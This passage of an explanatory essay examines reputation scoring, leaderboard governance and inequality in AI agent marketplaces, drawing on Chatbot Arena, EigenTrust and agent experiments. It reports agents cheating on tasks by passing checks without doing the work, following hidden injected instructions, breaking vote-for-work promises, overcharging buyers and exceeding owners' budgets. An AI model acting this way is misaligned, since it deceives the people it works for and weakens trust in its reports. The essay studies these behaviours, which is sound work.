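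Each simulated world had six identical agents and lasted 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little for each call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Three cybersecurity puzzles a day offered rewards of 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, lend or give away energy, stand for office and vote. In one version, the elected leader, called the allocator, decided which agents got the puzzles. In the other, the leader was a figurehead and the system assigned the puzzles at random.

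Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients over the course of each world, one for puzzles received so far and one for current energy. Inequality was 0.085 higher with an allocator. The difference was 0.122 for agents built on GPT models and 0.047 for those built on DeepSeek. Most of the overall increase came from energy, whose Gini coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for puzzles. Allocators also gave themselves work more often than figureheads received it by chance.

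The comparison uses 12 worlds, three for each combination of model and type of leader. Zhang and Shang compared the result with those from all 400 ways of relabelling the worlds within model families and got a *p*-value of 0.025, exactly the significance threshold they had set in advance. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, but its size is uncertain.

Real authority also had benefits. Worlds with an allocator averaged 2.7 fewer days when puzzles went unassigned, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. But agents began to trade votes for work. In the six allocator worlds, candidates made ten specific promises of puzzles and kept four. One candidate promised a voter a puzzle, won, gave that voter none and later admitted breaking its word. Agents in the figurehead worlds made no such promises, since the winner had nothing to give.

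A marketplace that gives trusted agents more votes could limit the effect on inequality by restricting what they vote on. Letting them review each other's code gives them less power than letting them decide who gets the next contract.

### Influence that a rater has to earn first

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced the influence limiter in 2007. It gives raters credit for improving predictions, whether or not they agree with the majority. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes it for sites that recommend films, books or web pages. Ratings of an item arrive one after another, and each one changes the site's prediction of how much a particular user will like it. Once that user has rated the item, the site can calculate whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse.

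A rater gains credit for improvements and loses it for damage. Before the next rating counts, the limiter scales it down so that

largest damage the rating can do = the rater's credit so far + *c* ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of fake identities the site's operators want to withstand, and *c* is the total damage they will accept from those identities. If *c* is 1 and *n* is 100, each new rater can do 0.01 units of damage. A rater that has improved predictions by a total of 0.05 units can do 0.06 units of damage. A rater that helps for a while and then turns dishonest can therefore do little more harm than the good it has already done.

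U would do much better under this rule. Once the truth was known, U would gain credit for having moved the prediction towards it, and V and W would lose credit or stay at their tiny starting allowance. Copying would gain almost no credit, because a rating that matches the site's current prediction hardly changes it.

Limiting new raters' influence means that good newcomers' first ratings barely count. Suppose each useful rating raises the rater's limit by the most damage that rating could have done, so the limit doubles each time. A rater who starts at 0.01 needs seven useful ratings to reach 1. If the site wants protection against 10,000 fake raters instead of 100, the starting limit is 0.0001 and the rater needs fourteen.

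Resnick and Sami proved that the information discarded from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n* ÷ *c*. They also proved that any system with the same protection must discard about that much in the worst case, because a well-informed rater and a lucky guesser cannot be told apart until they have rated many items. A system that had to withstand unlimited fakes would have to ignore everyone. Where new identities cost money or need proof of an owner, the operator can plan for fewer fakes and so discard less information.

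The limiter works only if someone later finds out the truth. That is easy for a film recommendation or code that can be tested, but harder for legal advice. The limiter also counts only the immediate damage of a rating, so an attacker might still use ratings to distort the site's later predictions.

### Pre-trusted peers and old votes

EigenTrust trusts a few peers from the start, so they don't have to prove themselves. The standard test network has 100 peers, three of them pre-trusted, according to *Decentralized Trust Management* (2019). If 20% of all trust goes to those three in every round, each has a score of at least 6.7%, while the other 97 average at most 0.8%. A pre-trusted peer's opinion then counts at least eight times as much as an average peer's, and the peer keeps its 6.7% minimum even if everyone else stops trusting it.

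Reducing the reserved share would weaken the pre-trusted peers but help closed groups whose members trust only one another. Such a group ends up with four times the trust that outsiders send it each round if the share is 20%, and 19 times if it is 5%. Pre-trusted peers also don't stop every attack. *Decentralized Trust Management* compared four metrics, including EigenTrust, and all four performed worse against participants that hid their dishonesty behind good behaviour.

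In Johnson's protocol, administrators choose the pre-trusted agents. They could replace these agents regularly, but that would leave the final say with the administrators.

Old influence can also fade. In Fortytwo, an inactive node loses a fixed percentage of its reputation each round. At 1% a round, it would have 37% left after 100 rounds. Johnson presents a different kind of decay as a safeguard against early entrants, but it doesn't directly lower their voting weight. It shrinks an agent's counts of good and bad outcomes by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. At the same rate, an agent with 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones that stops voting for 100 rounds returns with counts of 33 and 3.7, and its score is still 0.90. The smaller counts only make its next votes change its score more. After 500 idle rounds, a single vote against the majority would lower its score to 0.36.

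Fading also reduces the influence of honest agents that run less often. An owner who can afford to run an agent all day keeps their influence, while one who runs the same agent once a week loses influence between votes, however good the agent's judgement is.

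## The power of whoever runs the scoring

An operator chooses many settings, including how fast old influence fades, and each choice shifts work or influence from some agents to others.

| Operator's choice | Example | What it shifts |
|---|---|---|
| What to count | Total good reviews or the average | Totals favour busy agents, and averages favour careful ones |
| Whose ratings count | Everyone's or only those of verified buyers | Strict rules keep out fakes, but also users of free services |
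| What buyers see | A score alone or spare capacity too | Showing free capacity spread the loads in the freight market |
| How long a record lasts | For ever or with fading | Long records protect established agents, and fading favours those that work often |
| Who can appeal | Nobody, or any owner before an outside judge | Without appeals, owners pay for the operator's mistakes |
| Whether a record can move | Only on this marketplace or anywhere | A record that can't move ties the agent to the operator |

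Agent marketplaces have little history to study. Operators of AI model leaderboards have faced most of these choices for longer, and outsiders have examined one leaderboard closely.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Fortytwo also uses. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 10-point lead should win 51%.

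*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million contests among 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. The paper discloses that more than half of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Developers could test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels, see the results privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's image-understanding leaderboard. Google had 10 variants in testing and the start-up Reka had one. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs.

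Picking the best of many scores helps a developer even if all the variants are equally good, because every score contains some luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The uncertainty they reported implies that luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 11 points. On average, the best of 10 identical variants would then score about 17 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22.

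The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 of them, although another passage gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, the operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and loses them as new votes arrive.

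The objection to the 100-point figure is a good one, because such a gain would need a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants. Two different versions of one model that Singh and colleagues entered scored 38 points apart, which suggests roughly half that spread, though a single pair is weak evidence. But the operator's 11-point figure covers only luck. If the variants differ in quality, a developer that tests 27 of them also finds a better model, and keeps that advantage after the effect of luck fades. LMArena counts this as a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also says that any developer may test as many variants as its systems can handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. A small developer with one finished model still gains nothing from this.

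"Best" here also means best liked by the site's visitors. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to please human voters. Willison (2025) quotes the operator's complaint that Meta should have made this clearer. The public version did much worse on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

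### Exposure, data and better scores

The operator also decided how often visitors saw each model. A Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with up to 22% for an xAI model, 18% for a Meta model and 3.3% for a Reka model. The operator said it showed the best models more often, whoever had made them, to give visitors a better experience. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) published that September, a model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the uncertainty around that score.

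Each time a model appears, its developer gets data. A developer that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt that visitors send to it, while one whose model runs on someone else's servers could often get only 20% of the data. Appearing more often doesn't automatically raise a model's score, because the Bradley–Terry method accounts for which opponents it faced, and since July 2025 the operator has also given less weight to frequent pairings.

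Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena objected that the paper understated the share of open models, and gave a figure of 40.9%. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total. They disagree on whether it is fair that two companies received about as much data as 124 open models.

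To estimate what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same number of examples but with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, but brought little improvement on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI model, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain among human voters. Singh and colleagues had already reported a 98.6% correlation between results on ArenaHard and those on the live site. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data teaches a model to give the kind of answers that win on Arena, but it doesn't measure how many points a large developer has gained.

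Together, these rules could produce the cumulative advantage of the urn model. A high score brings exposure, exposure brings data, and data raises the next model's score. Singh and colleagues measured the links separately but didn't follow any developer through the whole loop.

Retirement removes a model from the loop. By April 2025, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operator had officially listed only 47 models as retired. Of the 205, 64% had open weights or were fully open source. Removals can also make the remaining scores less reliable, because the Bradley–Terry model uses shared opponents to compare two models that have never faced each other.

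### What the operator changed

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of late October 2026.

| Recommendation | Rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers still get these results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no published number |
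| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No rule about licences |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience |
| List every retired model | A public list exists |

Since September 2025, the operator has also marked a model's score as preliminary if the developer tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes have come in. In its first reply, the operator had promised a threshold of 2,000 new votes, but only for developers with more than 10 variants in testing. The final rule covers more developers but doesn't specify a number of votes.

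According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that offers a model on the site shortly before its general release must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the released version. If the two differ, the operator removes the model until it can test the released version. Meta's customised model would have broken this rule.

Developers still have few ways to contest a decision. The published rules list an email address and a feedback page, but no appeal procedure.

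### Changing what counts

Some of the largest changes in ranking come from revisions to the scoring rules rather than from private testing. In June 2026 the operator opened a leaderboard for agents, based on signals from their work for users. One signal measured how well an agent recovered after a mistake on the command line, a text interface for running programs. Suppose agent M makes one mistake in 100 commands and needs three turns to recover, while agent N makes 20 and recovers from each in one turn. N scored better under this rule. On 12 October the operator replaced it with the number of mistakes per command, under which M scores far better. Many models changed rank, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the operator had corrected a similar flaw in its measure of how well agents respond to users' corrections, which had given no credit to an agent that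 needed none.

Both new rules are probably better, and the operator explained them publicly. But a developer could have lost customers in September because of a rule that the operator dropped in October. The operator can also exclude older votes from a model's score. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July, without giving a reason in the changelog.

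Close rankings can depend on small decisions about which votes to keep. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top model on Chatbot Arena by removing two of 57,477 votes. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never have this effect. Still, the operator's filter for repeated prompts, which it strengthened in July 2025, discards about 10% of votes. The ranking code is public, but the operator releases only part of the data.

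### What a rank is worth and who pays for it

Developers treat a high rank as valuable. At a Google event in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as first on the leaderboard. ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다* gives this example from a paper by Sam Hind of the University of Manchester, who argues that such rankings turn AI development into a competition for attention. The example is evidence about marketing, not about how many customers or how much investment a first place brings. The closest experimental evidence comes from the mock shop of Besbes and colleagues, where an "overall pick" badge from the operator raised a product's sales among AI buyers. Companies choosing a model may check more carefully than those buyers did.

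The leaderboard has attracted investment for its operator. It became a company in April 2025, and investors valued it at $600 million in May and $1.7 billion the following January. LMArena (2026) said it sold evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, earning money at a rate of more than $30 million a year by December 2025. It named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with, and it ranks all three. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, because bond issuers pay for the ratings. An operator that depends on large developers has reason to write rules that suit them, even if no customer asks for a better score.

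### Scores of conduct

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, measures how models behave, whereas most leaderboards measure how well they perform. One of its 17 tests puts agents in 25 scenarios where they can cheat, for instance by passing a check without doing the task, and the tracker reports how often they cheat.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best on a different test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the agent read. A combined score would therefore depend heavily on how much weight the operator gave each test.

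According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At a rate of 4.1%, an agent with 50 chances a day would cheat about twice.

CheatBench, a rival test that the non-profit Center for AI Safety published in the autumn of 2026, gives very different numbers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* lists cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for the next best model, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Roughly the same models cheat most on both tests. But a company that hired only agents whose models cheat less than 10% of the time would accept one built on Opus 5.5 under Gray Swan's test and reject it under CheatBench.

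Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it built 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, whose models it scores. The early results don't appear to favour Nvidia. One of Nvidia's models followed hidden instructions in 94.3% of cases, the worst result, but neither that test nor the cheating test is among the 12 built with Nvidia.

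The company names researchers, developers, policymakers and businesses as intended users. Its co-founder Zico Kolter singles out firms that run an open-weight model on their own computers and need to know how it behaves without a developer's safeguards. He also hopes that developers will compete for better scores. Each score describes a model, so every agent built on that model starts with the same score. This helps an honest new agent that has no record of its own, but the score gives no information about the agent's owner.

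### AITRAP: an operator audits its own rules

*Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) covers nine days on AITRAP, a small platform where 22 AI agents earn credits by adding reasoning steps to shared problems. The first author created and runs the platform, and made the rule changes that the paper examines. The second author has no role in the platform.

On 19 October 2026, four agents held 97.2% of the total activity score. By 25 October, after two rounds of rule changes, the top four held 49.4%, or 56.7% if seats that may belong to one party count as one. The top ten still held 92% to 93%, so most of the share the top four lost went to agents ranked fifth to tenth. The Gini coefficient after the changes was 0.58, with an uncertainty range of 0.41 to 0.72.

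The paper can't show which change caused the fall. The first round of changes lowered the top tax rate on daily earnings from 98% to 75% and raised the bottom rate from zero to 25%, which by itself should have helped the largest earners. Two days later, a single update raised the rewards for less common kinds of step and changed how some agents chose their next step. There was also no comparison platform without the changes.

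The audit is more useful for showing how code can differ from an announced rule. The platform had announced a tenfold reward for extending a long chain of reasoning. In the code, a typical qualifying step earned 285 credits instead of 100, and only if it met four conditions. If an agent extended its own step first, nobody could ever earn the bonus for extending that step. Participants worked this out over three days from the platform's public data, without which the agents' owners would have had only the announcement. A few cases remain unexplained. Lei and Lei list nine possible reasons for the gap, from late documentation to a deliberate choice.

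On the last day of the study, the platform also stopped ranking agents by their balance of credits. Some agents had saved credits to climb the ranking, but accumulated assets count for only 20% of the new formula, while "truth maintenance" counts for 30%.

### Who should keep the record

A marketplace that keeps its own scores can enforce them by holding back a payment, lowering a cap or closing an account. It can also lock agents in by keeping their records when they leave. Agent J, from the earlier example, could earn $5,500 a month with full permissions but only $500 under the $100 cap. If its marketplace takes 5% and a rival takes 2%, moving would save J $165 a month. But if its record stayed behind, J would lose about $5,000 in business each month as a newcomer, and would need some 30 months of lower fees to recover from one month under the cap. The marketplace can therefore charge established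 agents more than its rivals do, and the better their records, the more it can charge.

Open registries would let J take its record with it. *AgentReputation* also argues that no single operator can be trusted to keep the log. A digital signature proves that an entry is genuine but not that the operator has kept all the others. The paper's design keeps the bulky evidence in ordinary storage and puts a fingerprint of it on a blockchain, which no participant can alter alone. The proposal comes from university researchers, who haven't tested it. Companies such as GateChain, which runs both a blockchain and an ERC-8004 service, have a commercial interest in keeping such records on a blockchain.

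A registry can't withhold a payment, and permanence doesn't make a record true, as the flagged feedback under ERC-8004 shows. Someone still has to turn the entries into a score, and whoever does so takes on part of the operator's power. Portability also has a weakness if owners can choose what to carry. An owner with ten agents could bring only the one with the best record to a new marketplace, just as a developer on Chatbot Arena could publish only its best variant.

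Others want a separate institution to do the checking. In *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI*, Riley (2026) calls for open and accountable bodies that vet agents on the public's behalf. He cites findings that between 12% and 20% of the add-ons in collections for OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, were malicious, and concludes that approving good software is more realistic than catching all the bad. He thinks the law gives little help. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but he points to analyses that find the Act poorly suited to agents. Riley heads the Data Transfer Initiative, which runs the registry he offers as a model. The registry checks who is behind a piece of software and how it handles personal data, so a buyer would learn little from it about how well an agent works.

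An independent agency earns no commission on the jobs its scores influence, but it still needs income. If the agents' owners pay, it has the same conflict as Arena. If buyers pay, as they do for the one-cent reports on OKX agents, it has less reason to flatter sellers, but a buyer who has paid for a grade can pass it on for free. An agency also can't enforce anything unless marketplaces or buyers act on its scores.

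Ruan's *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes preventing capture by having different bodies write the rules for agents, carry out the work and judge the results, with overseers in a separate institution from those they oversee. On AITRAP, by contrast, one person wrote the rules, ran the code and co-wrote the audit. Ruan also proposes a progressive tax to limit monopolies. Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, and the scheme runs on NetX's blockchain and uses its token. The scheme has a worked example but no trial with real agents. It would also need a way to choose the judges, and if votes went to the largest token holders, power could become concentrated as it did in Bittensor.

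Separate judges matter most for appeals. AITRAP lets any agent challenge a claim by putting down a stake. Of about 54 outcomes in the nine days, about 50 were bulk withdrawals, and the public log doesn't show who decided them. An owner who wants to contest a score needs to know who made the decision and on what evidence, and needs someone other than the scorer to review it.

If several agencies competed, each would have less power, and buyers could compare their grades. But owners would then advertise whichever grade made them look best. Under the two cheating tests, an owner whose agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5 could quote either 4.1% or first place.

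## Who gains and who loses among buyers, sellers and owners

When reputation works, it leads agents to cooperate where they would otherwise cheat one another, and this creates extra value. Buyers and sellers may split that value unevenly, and each agent's gains go to its owner. Some owners run far more agents, and better ones, than others do.

### Cooperation with and without reputation

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), tested what reputation adds in groups of 20 language-model agents that met in pairs in three scenarios. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that cooperate get 3 points each and two that cheat get 1 each, but if only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The instructions for this game described half of the agents as selfish and half as cooperative. In an energy-saving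 programme, everyone benefits if agents sign up, but each is more comfortable staying out. In an investment game, one agent hands over money, the money doubles, and the other agent either shares it as promised or keeps more.

RepuNet, a system by Ren and colleagues, works entirely through prompts. After each meeting, an agent describes its partner's conduct in words, rates it from −1 to 1 and updates its view of its own standing. It then decides whether to gossip about the partner and whether to stay connected. Each agent keeps its own ratings, so RepuNet has no public score and no operator.

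The table shows how often agents cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs with GPT-4o mini.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

If partners chose independently, Prisoner's Dilemma players would average about 2.9 points a round at the 93% cooperation rate with RepuNet and 1.3 at the 9% rate without it. The gaps were similar for Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet, and 10% and 25% of the time without it. Some of the effect may come from the prompts, which repeatedly asked agents to think about how others saw them.

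Well-rated agents formed dense clusters, and badly rated ones lost their connections. Gossip could cut a connection but not create one, so an isolated agent needed a new meeting to recover. Ren and colleagues don't report what these agents earned afterwards. Like feedback on eBay, gossip was mostly positive, at about 90% in the energy scenario, where Ren and colleagues measured its tone.

### Sellers who know more than their buyers

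In RepuNet's games, each agent finds out whether its partner kept its word. But buyers of repairs, medical treatment or legal advice often can't tell whether they needed what they paid for. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with GPT-5.1 agents, four as experts and four as buyers.

In each round, a buyer has a big or a small problem with equal probability and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment costs the expert $2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer. A buyer who stays out gets $1.60. Experts set a price for each treatment, find out what is wrong with each buyer, and can then cheat in three ways:

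- under-treatment, which leaves a big problem unsolved
- over-treatment, which uses the expensive treatment on a small problem
- overcharging, which bills the expensive price for the cheap treatment

The agents played 16 rounds. In one version, buyers could recognise each expert from round to round, so an expert could build a reputation with each buyer. In the other, the experts' labels changed every round. Standard theory predicts that this makes no difference. Everyone knows that round 16 is the last, so an expert has no reason to be honest in it. Buyers expect this, so honesty in round 15 brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

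Erlei and Meub gave the experts four objectives and simulated 15 markets for each version. The table shows how reputation changed the rate of each kind of cheating, in percentage points, and each side's total income without and with reputation. An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant. The incomes in the last two rows are the reported averages per round multiplied by four agents and 16 rounds.

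| Experts' objective | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Overcharging | Buyers' income | Experts' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | −5.7 | not reported | −2.1 | $103 → $184 | $131 → $139 |
| Own income | −0.4* | not reported | −1.8 | $160 → $55 | $84 → $100 |
| Fairness to the buyer | +1.3* | +21.6 | +0.2* | $355 → $283 | −$1 → $59 |
| Joint income | −7.4 | +11.3 | −11.7 | $399 → $411 | −$52 → −$68 |

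When experts had no objective, reputation made them slightly more honest, and buyers kept about nine tenths of the added income. These experts still under-treated 87% of the big problems. When experts were selfish, buyers earned less if they could recognise experts, and less than the $102 they would have received by staying out. They kept returning to experts who cheated them as long as the price was low. When experts cared about fairness, reputation moved income from buyers to experts.

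Over-treatment may have risen because buyers can tell when a problem remains unsolved but not when a treatment was unnecessary. An expert can therefore choose the expensive treatment to be safe, without risking its reputation. A software agent could similarly protect its rating by running an expensive model on simple jobs and charging the buyer for it.

The buyers' incomes don't fit the reported cheating very well. Selfish experts under-treated nearly everyone in both versions, so they should have solved about half of all problems either way. At the reported prices and trading rates, buyers would have earned about $79 without reputation and $67 with it, a much smaller loss than the table shows. For experts with no objective, the same calculation gives buyers $41 without reputation and $71 with it, so reputation helps them, but by less than the table shows. Chance differences in how many buyers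 had big problems may explain part of the discrepancy.

Erlei and Meub compare their results with a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which people played the same game. In that experiment, reputation cut under-treatment from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%. Sellers' average income per round rose from 2.36 to 2.65 while buyers' fell from 1.21 to 0.94, so the human sellers kept the benefit of their better behaviour. In both experiments, buyers learned only from their own dealings, so a cheating seller could always find another buyer who didn't know its record. A public score would remove that protection, but neither experiment included one.

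### When refusing a cheat costs a good name

RepuNet's agents punished cheats by refusing to deal with them, which is safe only if others approve of the refusal. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models 43,200 short scenes in which one person helps or refuses to help another, who has a good or bad reputation, and asked them to rate the first person as good or bad.

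Nearly all of them agreed that it is good to help someone in good standing and bad to refuse. They disagreed about people in bad standing, a case for which theorists have named four rules. Pires and colleagues estimated how much cooperation each would produce in a simulated population of 100 people. These people agree on everyone's reputation, can help someone by giving up a fifth of the benefit that person receives, and copy whichever strategies do well.

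| Rule | Helping a badly rated person | Refusing a badly rated person | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Suppose agent X cheats and gets a bad rating, and agent Y refuses to work with it. Under image scoring, that refusal gives Y a bad rating too. Agent Z deals only with well-rated agents, so it refuses Y and also gets a bad rating, though neither Y nor Z cheated. Under shunning, Y gets a bad rating whether it helps X or refuses.

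Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, with newer and larger versions usually closer to simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Its rule worked best when everyone shared the same reputations, but cooperation fell almost to zero when opinions were private, because people then disagreed about who deserved a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but held up much better when opinions were private.

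All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and they judged people, not AI agents. Pires and colleagues also assumed that everyone adopts the model's verdict. Still, if a marketplace uses a language model to rate conduct, replacing that model could change which refusals the marketplace punishes. The tested models also moved towards image scoring, which punishes every refusal, when told that the goal was to maximise cooperation.

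A marketplace that counts declined jobs could lower the rating of an agent that turns down a customer it suspects of cheating. Sellers who can't risk a lower rating would then have to accept such customers. Scoring only completed jobs avoids this problem.

### How money becomes reputation

Scores describe agents, but owners collect the income. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe three ways in which owners can differ:

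- **Availability** is whether someone can get and use an agent at all. It depends on price, law, language and skill, and access to an AI model is not enough without the software that turns it into a working agent.
- **Quality** includes intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness in bargaining.
- **Quantity** is how many agents an owner can run at once.

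"Agentic Inequality" describes three ways people's access to AI agents can differ: whether they have agents, how good those agents are, and how many they have. The paper argues that this differs from earlier gaps in access to technology because owners can hand over whole tasks to many agents, and those agents compete directly with other people's. The paper is about inequality in general, but each of these three advantages can also help an owner's agents earn a better reputation.

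An owner who gets a working agent early starts collecting reviews before rivals arrive, and that lead can grow over time. Better agents succeed more often. If a marketplace opens its large jobs to agents with a Beta score of at least 0.90, as in the earlier example of J and L, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time will eventually qualify, while one that succeeds 85% of the time will qualify only by luck.

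Owning more agents helps even if every agent is equally good. Suppose a large owner has 100 agents and a small owner has one, and each agent has done ten jobs with a 90% chance of success on each. An agent with ten good reviews has a Beta score of 11 ÷ 12 = 0.92 and passes the threshold, but one with nine good reviews and one bad one has 0.83 and fails. Each agent has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of a perfect record. The large owner can expect about 35 agents to pass. The small owner has about a 65% chance that its only agent fails, and after one bad review that agent needs eight more good ones in a row to pass.

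Those 35 agents were only lucky, but the large owner can retire the other 65 and send all its future work through the 35. Bad luck does the large owner almost no harm, while the small owner has no other agent to fall back on.

The large owner could also run all 100 copies under one identity, which would then have 900 good reviews out of 1,000. This would be better if the marketplace used the Wilson score, which favours long records. The pooled agent would score 0.88, compared with 0.72 for a lucky agent with ten perfect reviews and 0.60 for the small owner's agent with nine out of ten. An owner with many agents can therefore choose whichever arrangement scores higher under the marketplace's formula.

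Sharp and colleagues point out that adding copies of the same agent to a problem brings steeply diminishing returns, because the copies produce similar answers. That limit doesn't apply to reputation, since 100 identical agents working for 100 different customers can collect 100 reviews. The owner of those agents has to pay for all the work, though, and if the early jobs lose money, it has partly bought its advantage.

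### Better agents and better deals

A better agent can also get its owner a better price. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI buyers and sellers bargained over real electronics, cars and homes. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both sides, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. These percentages compare average payments of around $1.4 million, so they mostly reflect home sales. Weaker buyers also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B accepted prices above its owner's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

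In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. The agents traded in four parallel markets, and the employees exchanged the goods from only one. In two of the markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

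The owners barely noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A reputation score based on customer satisfaction would therefore have rated the models about equally and given nobody with Haiku a reason to switch. A score that compared each price with what similar items sold for would have shown the difference.

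In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargaining over supply contracts reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint gain. More capable models created more value in total, but the split depended mainly on which company had made the model and how patient each side was. The most capable models also took the longest, averaging 3.25 rounds of offers against 2.75 for the weakest, which is a disadvantage when delays cost money. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) finds that exploitative bargaining patterns persist among leading models despite gains in capability.

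### Whether cheap agents even things out

Agents could also help people who have the least. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could compare prices, challenge an unfair charge or coordinate a complaint with other customers. They think the main obstacle is that websites block agents, often secretly and without distinguishing a customer's agent from a malicious bot. Sharp and colleagues add that falling costs could let a start-up do work that once required a large staff, and that a basic agent may be good enough for most tasks.

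An agent doesn't have to be the best to help the person using it. Someone who has never been able to pay a lawyer gains from a mediocre legal agent, even if the other side has an excellent one. People selling services, however, have to compete, because buyers compare sellers. Cheap agents make it easier for a small owner to offer a service, but they also make it easier for thousands of others, and none of them starts with a track record. Cheaper agents are therefore likely to help small owners more as buyers than as sellers, unless marketplaces also make it easier to build a first track record.

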